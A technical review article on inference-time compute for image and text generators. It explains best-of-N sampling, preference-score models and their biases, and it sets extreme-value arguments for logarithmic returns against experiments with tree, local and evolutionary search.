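# Does extra sampling keep improving human-preference scores? Inference-time compute in generative models

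## How generators spend extra compute, and how preference is scored

A generative model produces pictures or text on request, and it can give different results for the same request. Inference-time compute is the computation used to produce an answer after the model has been trained. One simple way to use more of it is to generate several outputs, score them with a second model, and keep the best-scoring one.

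A text-to-image model might draw 16 pictures for the prompt "A panda bear as a mad scientist", which comes from a web app where people make pictures and choose between them. A few pictures show the panda with three arms, and a few have no laboratory. A preference model, trained on people's choices between pictures, gives each one a numerical score. The worst might get −0.6, a middling one 0.4 and the best 1.4. The program shows the user the highest-scoring picture and discards the other 15.

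The name for this procedure is best-of-N, here with N = 16; papers on images also call it random search. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it as

x* = arg max r(xᵢ, c), for i = 1, …, N

where c is the prompt, the xᵢ are the candidates and r is the score. The generator itself stays as it was. For a sum or a chess problem there is a right answer to check against. For a panda or a wedding speech there is none, so r has to stand in for human taste.

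### Where the candidates come from

Most image generators in this literature are diffusion models. Engineers add noise to real images and train a neural network to remove it. To make a new image, the sampler starts from a grid of random numbers. In each denoising step, the network estimates a clean image from the grid and the prompt, and the sampler moves the grid part of the way towards that estimate. The steps repeat until no noise is left. If the sampler adds no fresh noise between steps, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image. The seed (the number that initializes the random number generator) determines the starting noise.

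An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece. A language model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Some image generators do the same with pieces of a picture. Each token stays in the text once drawn, even an unlucky one, and later tokens have to build on it, so two answers to the same request can diverge within a sentence.

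Seeds therefore differ in quality as well as in content. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that most models produce vastly different images on each run of the same prompt, and that picking the best of only three improved the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed one prompt with several seeds through 40 denoising steps and scored the clean image that the model predicted at each step. All the candidates scored low up to step 15. Good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and only after that did the scores generally separate good candidates from bad ones. This is a problem for guided search, which uses scores during generation to decide which unfinished outputs to continue.

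Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, report that the gains from adding denoising steps typically flatten after a few dozen. They attribute this to two errors that build up during sampling. The sampler follows a continuous path in finite steps, and the network's estimate at each point is only approximate. More steps reduce the first error but not the second. Without fresh noise, the same starting noise also leads to much the same picture regardless of the number of steps. If that picture shows a panda with three arms, 500 steps will most likely make it slightly cleaner but leave the extra arm. The researchers therefore use the extra compute to search for better starting noise.

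Ma, Tong and colleagues measure compute in number of function evaluations (NFE), meaning forward passes through the generator. FLUX.1-dev, the main text-to-image model in their tests, uses 30 passes per picture. At that rate, 16 pictures take 480 NFE, and the search budget of 2,880 NFE in one of their comparisons is enough for 96. NFE usually leaves out the scoring model's compute. It also counts a pass through a small network the same as a pass through a large one, so they use arithmetic operations instead when they compare generators of different sizes.

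### From choices to a score

Training a preference model starts with people who see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. The usual assumption, which goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, is that every output has a hidden strength r and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The best panda scores 1.4 and the middling one 0.4. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the best panda a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, of being chosen. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the picture the person chose. The penalty here is 0.31 if the person chose the best panda and 1.31 if they chose the other. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all pairs as small as it can. Preference models for text learn in the same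 way.

The win probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so a score of zero has no special meaning, and a 1.4 from one scoring model can't be compared with a 22 from another. Each extra point of lead also adds less to the win rate. Against the middling panda, a picture with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, a lead of 2 wins 88% and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Scores can therefore keep rising at a steady rate while the win rates for the same pictures level off.

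Such a model's accuracy is limited because people often disagree about which picture is better. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. Their model, ImageReward, matched the human choice on 65.1% of its test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators agree more when the pictures differ more in quality. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its predecessor, 1.4. Best-of-N seems closer to the second case, or harder, because all 16 pandas come from one generator.

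### The scores, and what they miss

Some scores measure only whether the picture fits the prompt. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to turn pictures and captions into vectors, with matching ones close together. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5. CLIP was not trained on human preferences, and it is weak at telling who does what to whom. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, point out that it can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Their VQAScore turns the prompt into a question, "Does this figure show …?", and takes the probability that a question-answering model gives to the answer "Yes". VQAScore handles relations between objects much better,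 but it also uses no preference data, so an ugly picture of the right things can score close to 1.

The LAION aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's appearance. The predictor takes CLIP's image vectors as input and was trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images. It doesn't receive the prompt, so a beautiful image of a polar bear can outscore a decent image of a panda even when the prompt asked for a panda.

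Dedicated preference models are meant to cover both. ImageReward was trained on 136,892 comparisons across 8,878 prompts. Its annotators rated each picture for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built the web app with the panda prompt and trained PickScore on over 500,000 choices by its users. Unlike hired annotators, these users knew what they had wanted to see. PickScore's creators report that it sometimes gives a higher score to the more attractive picture even when another fits the prompt better.

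Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on 798,090 choices made by 57 people. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), these annotators were told to put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts overlook some subjects, including logos and graphic design. For the successor, *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons, added good real photographs, and replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model (a language model that also takes images).

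Larger scorers were more accurate, but the gain varied by task. Su and colleagues had each scorer choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for the same picture, so the picture's visual appeal could not decide the choice. On captions about object positions, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance, while HPSv3 reached 85.9%. On one of the two counting tests, HPSv3 reached only 62.7%. If a verifier cannot count, it will not reliably find the picture with four stop signs, even when the generator produces more candidates.

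HPSv3 also strongly favours polished images. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), a prompt asked for black-and-white film, but a colour picture scored 10.953 and a black-and-white one 9.276. Under the simple Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the wrong picture should win about 84% of the time. This is only one example, but *Position* (2025), a paper on how preference models narrow artistic expression, found the same tendency on average. When prompts asked for deliberately unattractive photographs, HPSv3 scored clean generated images 5.90 points higher than real photographs that fitted the request. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that scores from PickScore, HPSv3 and a later version of HPSv2 rose with the attractiveness of the face, while the link was weakest for ImageReward. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends the series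 again with newer data, but lists style faithfulness and cultural context among the things it does not model directly.

The most common benchmark for open-ended text is Arena-Hard, which takes difficult prompts from real users and has a strong language model judge each answer against that of a fixed baseline model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, at a cost of $20 per evaluation. That agreement is about the ranking of whole models, so it does not show that the judge can tell which of 16 answers by one model a person would like best.

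The metrics use very different scales. In the table below, the values for CLIPScore, the aesthetic score, ImageReward and PickScore are averages without search, as reported by Ma, Tong and colleagues. The values for HPSv2 and HPSv3 come from the papers that introduced them.

| Score | What the number is | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 2.5 × cosine similarity, roughly 0 to 1 | 0.71 for FLUX.1-dev |
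| VQAScore | Probability of "Yes", 0 to 1 | Varies with the prompt |
| LAION aesthetic | Predicted human rating, about 1 to 10 | 5.79 for FLUX.1-dev |
| ImageReward | Bradley–Terry score, can be negative | 0.97 for FLUX.1-dev |
| PickScore | Scaled similarity from a retrained CLIP | 22.39 for Stable Diffusion XL |
| HPSv2 | 100 × cosine similarity from a retrained CLIP | About 23 to 28 across generators |
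| HPSv3 | Bradley–Terry score, can be negative | −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 10.55 for Kolors |
| Arena-Hard | Win rate against a baseline model, in per cent | 50 means level with the baseline |

The strongest generator in HPSv2's 2023 comparison scored about five points higher than the weakest, so a half-point gain on HPSv2 is not small, though the same gain would be small on HPSv3.

### Verifier and evaluator

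The verifier is the scoring model that picks the winner. The evaluator then measures the winner, and may be another model, a benchmark or a group of people. Using the same score for both is a problem because the highest verifier score cannot fall as candidates are added. Adding a seventeenth panda to the sixteen either raises that score or leaves it unchanged. How fast it rises depends partly on how much the candidates vary, but doesn't show whether people like the result.

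Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose one picture out of 100 for each of 100 prompts, then asked people to judge the choices. People preferred PickScore's choice to a single picture from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's choice from the same hundred 85.1% of the time. The hundred pictures came from 5 starting noises and 20 wordings of the prompt, some with additions like "award-winning, professional", so the experiment does not isolate the effect of trying more seeds. Rewording alone does not seem to explain the preference, though, because a random picture from the reworded prompts lost to PickScore's choice 82.0% of the time, more often than the picture from the plain prompt did. The experiment compares one picture with a hundred and tests nothing in between, so it cannot show how preference changes as the number of samples grows.

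Changing the evaluator is also a weaker check when the new one resembles the old. PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. If a search with PickScore also raises HPSv2, the images may be better, or both scores may be higher for the same superficial features, such as attractive faces. Human raters are a stricter test, although they are slow and expensive and often disagree.

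Whether extra sampling keeps helping depends on three questions. Does the verifier's score keep rising as the budget grows, and how quickly? Do metrics not used for selection rise too, or does real quality fall while the verifier's score climbs (over-optimisation)? And when people compare the winner out of 16 samples with the winner out of 1,000, do they prefer the second?

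## The case for logarithmic returns

The argument for slow returns starts with counting and doesn't depend on the details of the generator or the scoring model. Suppose a program has generated 16 pictures of a panda and now generates 16 more. All 32 come from the same process, so each is equally likely to be the best, and there is a 50% chance that the best is one of the new pictures. To get another 50% chance of improvement, the program has to generate 32 more pictures, and then 64 more for the next.

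By the same reasoning, the Nth picture beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/N. If the first picture counts as a record, the expected number of record scores in N draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ log N + 0.58

where log is the natural logarithm. That comes to 3.4 records in 16 draws and 7.5 in 1,000. The count is the same for every generator and every score, as long as the draws are independent and no two outputs tie. Models differ in how much each record adds, and that depends on the upper tail of the scores: how quickly outputs become rarer as the score goes up.

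### Four kinds of tail

As a rule of thumb, the best of N draws should land near the score that a single draw beats with probability 1/N, because on average one of the N draws will beat that score. This rule gives the growth rate for any tail.

With an exponential tail, the chance of a score above x is e^(−x/s), where s sets the scale. Setting this equal to 1/N gives s log N as an estimate of the best of N scores. An exponential tail has the same shape above any starting point, so each record beats the last by s on average. The exact expected best is therefore s times the expected number of records, or s × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). This grows logarithmically, with every doubling of N adding about 0.69s, however large N already is.

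A Gaussian (bell curve) has a thinner tail. The chance of landing more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the rule gives x ≈ √(2 log N), which grows more slowly than log N. *First Finish Search* (2025) states this as the limit for very large N. At practical budgets the formula overestimates. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.72 standard deviations, while the exact value is 3.24. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) subtracts a correction of (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)), which lowers the estimate to 3.12.

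| N | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | √(2 log N) | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.21 |

Sixteen draws give more than half the gain over the mean that a thousand give. If E(N) is the value in the second column, the expected best of N scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + σE(N). *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses this form to forecast the best scores at large budgets from small samples.

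The formula also applies to the pandas. If their scores are Gaussian, the winner's 1-point lead over the middling panda, which scored 0.4, is about 1.77σ. That makes σ about 0.57, so the best of 1,000 pandas should score about 2.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, and if the score matched people's taste perfectly, people would choose the best of 1,000 over the best of 16 about 70% of the time. The last 984 pictures would therefore add slightly less than the first 15 extra pictures, which gave the best of 16 a 73% win rate over the middling panda.

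Chance variation in the winning score also makes the curve harder to measure. *Sample, Don't Search* puts this variation on the order of σ/√(2 log N), which is about 0.27σ at 1,000 draws. Doubling the number of draws again would raise the score by less than that, so an experiment has to average over many prompts to detect the slope.

Some scores have a ceiling, as VQAScore does at 1. If the chance of a draw landing within a distance g of the ceiling shrinks as g^a for small g, the rule gives a gap between the best of N draws and the ceiling that shrinks as N^(−1/a). If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a is 1 and the expected gap is exactly 1/(N + 1): 0.2 at four draws, 0.06 at 16 and 0.015 at 64. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a reward equal to minus the squared error, whose ceiling is zero. If the model's answers spread smoothly around the target, a is 1/2 and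 the gap shrinks as 1/N². In both examples, the gap follows a power law while the score flattens out.

In the fourth case, the score distribution has a heavy tail, and the best score grows as a power of N rather than logarithmically. The chance of a score above x falls only as (s/x)^a, so the best of N draws grows as sN^(1/a). At a = 2, four times as many draws double the best score.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, build on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, a classical result about maxima. If the suitably rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel for light tails such as the exponential and the Gaussian, Weibull for scores with a ceiling, and Fréchet for heavy tails. So the question for preference scores is whether their tails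 are heavy.

The limited evidence points to light tails. Li and colleagues had a small language model finish each of two partial solutions to a competition maths problem 5,000 times and scored the results with a reward model. The full set of scores was lopsided, but a Gaussian fitted to the top 20% matched closely, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit). Yano and colleagues, with 10,000 answers per problem, found that distributions from the three families fit real reward scores reasonably well. Both teams used problems with a right answer, so their results may not apply to tasks without one, such as generating images or writing speeches. However, three image scores, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2, cannot have heavy upper tails because they are scaled cosine similarities, and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

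### The limit on real quality

The argument so far applies to the verifier's own score. A second argument applies to the gold reward, a better measure that stands in for true human preference, and it holds for any verifier used to select samples.

Rank all the outputs that a model could give to a prompt from worst (0) to best (1) by the verifier's score. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of N has a rank with density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the output distribution from the model's own, and for this density it works out to

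log N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the base model, which is 1.84 at N = 16 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the improvement in expected true reward is limited by the square root of this divergence. If true quality follows a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the limit is σ√(2 × KL), or 1.92σ at 16 draws and 3.44σ at 1,000. A perfect verifier would come close to these limits, reaching 1.77σ and 3.24σ. A better scoring model can bring the gains closer to the limit, but cannot make the limit grow faster than the square root of log N.

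Most verifiers will stay well below this limit. If score and quality are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρσE(N). At a correlation of 0.5, sixteen draws yield 0.88σ and a thousand yield 1.62σ. The gain grows with N as it would under perfect correlation, but is half as large. The view that large budgets exploit the scoring model depends on whether the correlation holds among the very highest scores, which is a separate dispute.

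The bound can also be far too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the formula grows without limit while the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2. This happens when a model has two equally likely answers, because further sampling has little effect once selection almost always returns the better one.

### Five hundred images per prompt

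Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, measured the curve for images. They used Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model with two billion parameters that builds each image in 13 passes, from coarse to fine. They generated 500 images for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a test set for image generators, and scored all 100,000 with ImageReward, the LAION aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore. For each budget k from 1 to 500, they picked k of each prompt's images at random, kept the highest score, and repeated this ten times.

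All three verifiers gave a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, which the researchers describe as

expected maximum ≈ α log k + β

with different constants for each verifier. They do not report the constants, but their results for random search at fixed budgets show the size of the effect. ImageReward averaged 0.94 for a single image and 1.41 for the best of 54. It then reached 1.48 at 195 images and 1.52 at 390. The aesthetic score went from 6.06 to 6.92, 7.08 and 7.19 at the same budgets. Four-fifths of the ImageReward gain had arrived by the 54th image, at a cost of 702 NFE, and the remaining fifth took the total to 5,070.

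ImageReward rose by about 0.08 per doubling up to 54 images and by about 0.04 per doubling after that. The rate would have stayed constant under a pure logarithm, so these few points look more like the Gaussian table. A later section discusses how well such data can distinguish between curves. The rate was similar for a different kind of generator, FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model six times larger. Riise and colleagues quote Ma, Tong and colleagues' result that 96 images raised its ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.58, or about 0.09 per doubling.

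The verifier in this experiment is also the evaluator, but that weakens the case for logarithmic returns less than it might seem. Samples are selected by the verifier's score, so that score should rise more readily than any other measure, and even its gains slow early. Riise and colleagues call the pattern "a fundamental limitation of random search" and turn to beam search, which reuses partly generated images.

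### Open-ended text

For text, the clearest budget curves come from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team, at NVIDIA, sampled up to 16 answers to each Arena-Hard prompt from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model of the same size to choose one. They also built a system in which one model writes a draft, a second comments on it and a third edits it using the comments, and they scaled up each part separately. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

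| What grows from 2 to 16 | Arena-Hard at 2 | Arena-Hard at 16 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in plain best-of-N | 86.4 (84.6–88.1) | 88.5 (87.3–90.0) | 0.7 |
| Drafts that go through comments and editing | 89.0 (87.6–90.2) | 90.2 (88.6–91.4) | 0.4 |
| Useful comments per draft | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 89.0 (87.5–90.3) | 0.7 |
| Edited versions per set of comments | 88.4 (86.7–89.6) | 89.6 (88.2–90.9) | 0.4 |

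The intervals overlap in every row. Both sides use the same prompts, so the differences may be more reliable than the overlap suggests, but they are too small to show the shape of a curve. Arena-Hard scores are win rates, so they also compress gains near the top, but converting them with the Bradley–Terry formula removes most of that distortion. By that formula, an answer that beats the baseline 88.5% of the time should win roughly 55% of direct comparisons with one that beats it 86.4% of the time, a gain that required eight times the sampling.

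Combining eight drafts with 16 useful comments each did better, scoring 91.0 for about as many generated tokens as plain best-of-16. Replacing the reward model with a newer selection model raised the score to 92.7, a larger gain than two doublings of best-of-N gave. Defenders of logarithmic returns can accept both results because a better procedure or verifier raises the starting score, and in each row of the table a further doubling still added less than a point.

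Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare the combined system with a single ordinary answer on 50 prompts, 44 of which produced valid judgements. They judged the system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. Excluding ties, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Arena-Hard leans heavily towards maths, coding and logic, so it only partly tests taste.

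Newer work tests more open-ended writing but provides less evidence about the slope. *StoryAlign* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and used a specialised story reward model to pick one. The reward model picked the inferior story in fewer than 30% of cases. This result is useful for assessing selection, but *StoryAlign* tested only one sampling budget, so it doesn't show how returns change with more samples.

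Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, varied the number of sampled answers from 1 to 64 but did not use a preference model. Their program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar answers, and returns the most central member of the largest group. A language model then graded the chosen answers to 120 open-ended prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Across three small models, the largest gain at any number of samples was 0.30 points. The same procedure raised accuracy on maths problems by 10 to 29 percentage points.

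They trace the difference to a lack of variety. When one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered the same open-ended prompt repeatedly, a median of 97% of its answers fell into one group. For the version without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the figure was 38%. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in which factors they listed. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, did not help. It lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17.

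These gains come from voting, which returns the most typical answer. They don't measure best-of-N, which uses a preference model to select an exceptional one. The grouping method also counts two answers with the same template as alike even when their content differs. Still, the finding about variety is relevant to any selection method. In the formula μ + σE(N), near-identical answers make σ small, which reduces the gain at every budget. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their comments. At a fixed temperature, they found very few new ones beyond 16 samples and had to mix several temperatures to get more.

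### Plateaus without a scoring model

In June 2025, Choi, Kim and Kim reported even flatter returns in *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models*. They wanted the search to run on home graphics cards, which have too little memory for a separate scoring model, so they scored each starting noise with the generator's own attention maps. These maps record which regions of the picture the network links to each word of the prompt. Three published methods, CONFORM, InitNO and Self-Cross guidance, turn the maps into a loss that is low when each object in the prompt has its own clear region.

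The team gave each method up to 300 loss calculations and kept the starting noise with the lowest loss. The prompts named two subjects, such as "a bear and a red balloon". GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judged whether both subjects appeared, whether they were recognisable and whether they were blended together. On pairs of animals, plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 52.6%, while CONFORM scored 79.2% after 10 loss calculations and 78.5% after 300. The rise from 52.6% to 79.2% does not come from selection alone, because these methods also adjust the noise or the unfinished image.

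Choi and colleagues conclude that no method improved consistently beyond 10 calculations. The results for CONFORM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 clearly support this, since its score was slightly lower at 300 calculations than at 10 on all four sets of prompts. The results for InitNO are less clear. It uses 10 calculations per candidate, so the same increase took it from one candidate to 30, and its score ended between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher on all four sets. That is a small gain over almost five doublings, but a shallow logarithmic slope would produce much the same result.

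The team attributes this to the losses not fully capturing whether the picture matches the prompt. In the earlier formula, this means the correlation ρ between score and quality is close to zero among the better candidates. Searching more noises still finds lower losses on average, but with CONFORM the pictures did not improve.

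## The case for sustained gains from better search

Best-of-N uses the scores only once, at the end. After 999 images of pandas, the scores may show a clear pattern, such as close-ups beating wide shots, but the thousandth image is still generated in the same way as the first. Researchers who expect sustained gains blame this for the slow improvement. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, call best-of-N "passive filtering" and object that it spends the full amount of compute on images that end up with low scores. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, add that most rival methods discard their intermediate results after each run, so extra compute produces more candidates without improving the choice of where to search.

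In this view, the counting argument for slow returns holds only for independent draws. In guided search, each new candidate depends on the scores so far, so the chance that the Nth candidate scores higher than all earlier ones can stay above 1/N.

### How much better search could do

In a simplified example, picking the best option at each step raises the score more than picking the best finished picture. Suppose a picture takes 13 decisions to build, each decision adds an independent Gaussian amount to the final score, and the search can measure each amount immediately. If the scores of whole pictures have standard deviation σ, each decision's amount has standard deviation σ/√13. The best of four options is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best of four at every step gains 13 × 1.03 × σ/√13, or 3.7σ, in 52 trials. Picking the best of 52 whole pictures gains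 about 2.3σ, and even the best of 1,000 gains only 3.24σ.

Returns still diminish in this example, but they start at a much higher rate. Doubling the options per step from four to eight adds 1.4σ, while going from best-of-52 to best-of-104 adds less than 0.3σ. For very large numbers of options, the curve has the same shape as best-of-N but is √13 (about 3.6) times as steep.

Real generators violate both assumptions, because later decisions depend on earlier ones and a half-finished picture is hard to score. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the advantage remains.

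Many of the experiments measure gains by how much compute they save, for example by reaching the same score with a fifth of the compute. If the best-of-N score grows as α log N, a fivefold saving adds α log 5 at every budget. That raises the whole curve but leaves its slope unchanged, so the next doubling of compute adds no more to the score than before. The slope becomes steeper only if the saving grows with the budget.

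### Local search around a good starting noise

Ma, Tong and colleagues tested the simplest way to use earlier scores. Their zero-order search begins with one random starting noise, the pivot. It tries a few noises at a fixed distance from the pivot, turns each into a picture, makes the noise behind the highest-scoring picture the new pivot, and repeats. The method needs no gradients, but it relies on similar noises producing similarly good pictures. In another study, He and colleagues found signs of this when they mapped noises for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev in two dimensions. Neighbouring points tended to have similar ImageReward scores.

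Ma, Tong and colleagues also tried searching during denoising, a method they call search over paths. It partly denoises a few pictures, adds fresh noise to make several variants of each, denoises the variants a little further than the originals and keeps the best. It repeats this until no noise is left.

Neither zero-order search nor search over paths beat random search (best-of-N). On the DrawBench prompts, with FLUX.1-dev and 2,880 function evaluations (NFE) for each method, ImageReward was 1.58 for random search, 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths. With the aesthetic predictor as the verifier, the scores were 6.38, 6.33 and 6.31, respectively.

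The researchers attribute this to the search being local. A local search has to improve the noise it starts with, which is usually mediocre, while 96 independent draws will probably include a few excellent ones. They had also hoped that small steps would slow the search's drift towards the verifier's biases, so a slightly lower verifier score is not a complete failure, but it doesn't support the claim that search raises scores faster.

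A larger budget did not help zero-order search. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran it for 20 rounds with ten neighbours each, or 200 images in total. It scored lower on ImageReward than best-of-200 did, with 1.54 against 1.67 on FLUX.1-dev and 1.31 against 1.54 on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) extends local search to samplers that add fresh noise at every step. At each step, the method tries several noises, most of them close to the current best and a small share ε drawn afresh. It scores the network's estimate of the clean picture for each, moves to the best noise, and repeats this a few times before the next step. Ramesh and Mardani report improvements of up to 164% over generation without search, and results that match or exceed those of a tree search that uses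 much more compute. A later test at equal compute, described below, was far less favourable.

### Passing final scores back through a tree

Methods that choose between unfinished images usually score the network's estimate of the clean image. Jain and colleagues tested such estimates in a small diffusion model that generates points on a plane, and found them accurate late in denoising but close to random near the start. Xu and colleagues similarly found that good images began to stand out only after step 15 of 40. A search that prunes or copies candidates earlier than that risks choosing almost at random.

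Diffusion Tree Search, the version of Jain and colleagues' method that looks for a single high-scoring output, scores only finished pictures and uses the results to revise its earlier choices. It stores all its work in a tree. Each node is a partly denoised picture, and the branches below it are different ways to continue. One round has four steps:

1. Start at the root and keep following the branch with the highest estimated value, plus a bonus for branches with few visits.
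2. On reaching a node with room for another branch, add one by sampling a new denoising step.
3. Denoise from there to a finished picture.
4. Score the picture and update the estimated value of every node on the path back to the root.

The bonus is c√(log n / m), where n is the number of visits to the parent, m the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant that sets how much the search explores. The number of branches a node may have also grows with its visits, so promising regions get more attention. The update in step 4 aims at the value

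V(parent) = (1/λ) log [average of e^(λV(child))]

This is close to an ordinary average over the children when λ is small and close to the maximum when λ is large. For values in between, it favours branches that lead to many good pictures over branches that lead to just one by chance.

The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 passes per picture and branching at the start and at four later points. Tree search scored higher than best-of-N and FK-Steering on 200 DrawBench prompts, with ImageReward as the verifier. FK-Steering, a particle method, denoises a fixed number of pictures side by side and periodically replaces low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones.

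Jain and colleagues used budgets of up to 100,000 NFE, enough to generate 2,000 pictures, in tests with the aesthetic predictor and 45 prompts that each named an animal. FK-Steering scored highest at every budget, but its pictures were visibly over-optimised.

Jain and colleagues report matching best-of-N with up to five times less compute. On Infinity-2B, random search added 0.04 points per doubling at the larger budgets. At that rate, a fivefold saving (2.3 doublings) equals about 0.09 points. That would be a useful gain, but a single figure of "up to five times" doesn't show whether the saving grows with the budget.

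The same paper includes one of the few tests of guided search on open-ended text. A small language model that generates text by diffusion rather than word by word completed 15 short prompts, such as "The city", with 64 tokens each. Tree search achieved the highest scores as the budget grew, up to 262,144 NFE, which is enough compute for 4,096 ordinary completions. But the verifier was a classifier that estimates whether a sentence is grammatical. A completion can be grammatical and still dull, so the scores are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the result.

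### Evolving a population of noises

EvoSearch, the method of He and colleagues, avoids the weakness of a single starting point by working with a whole population of noises. It finishes and scores a picture for each noise and carries the top few over unchanged. To fill the remaining places, it repeatedly draws a small random group from the population and takes the best member as a parent. This gives good noises a chance even when they are not the very best, which keeps the population varied. Each parent then produces a child:

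child = √(1 − β²) × parent + β × fresh noise

The square root keeps the variance at 1, as the generator requires. The team used β = 0.3, which gives the child a correlation of 0.95 with its parent. In later generations, the search mutates partly denoised pictures saved from earlier rounds, so each new candidate needs only the remaining denoising steps.

On DrawBench, with 50 passes per picture and either ImageReward or CLIPScore as the verifier, EvoSearch scored higher than best-of-N and particle sampling across the budgets tested. He and colleagues report that on FLUX.1-dev the baselines levelled off at about 10,000 NFE while EvoSearch continued to improve. Best-of-N generates 200 pictures with that budget, and if scores are Gaussian, another 200 would raise the expected best score by only about 0.22σ. The levelling-off may therefore reflect the usual slowing of gains rather than a hard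 limit.

The size of the gain is less certain. In a test on ten prompts, using 100 times the compute needed to generate one image, EvoSearch scored 0.18 on ImageReward and best-of-N scored 0.16. Both scores are strangely low for such a large search, since Riise and colleagues' best-of-54 reached 1.41, though with a different generator.

For video, He and colleagues report scores 32.8% higher than best-of-N on Wan 1.3B and 23.6% higher on HunyuanVideo, with the preference model VideoReward as the verifier. These percentages mean little, because preference scores have no natural zero and can be negative. The larger Wan model scored −1.24 in one of their comparisons.

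He and colleagues also varied how they divided a budget of about 7,000 NFE between generations. Most divisions gave similar results, but the size of the first, random generation mattered most, and making it small clearly lowered the final score. Even an evolutionary search seems to depend heavily on random sampling at the start.

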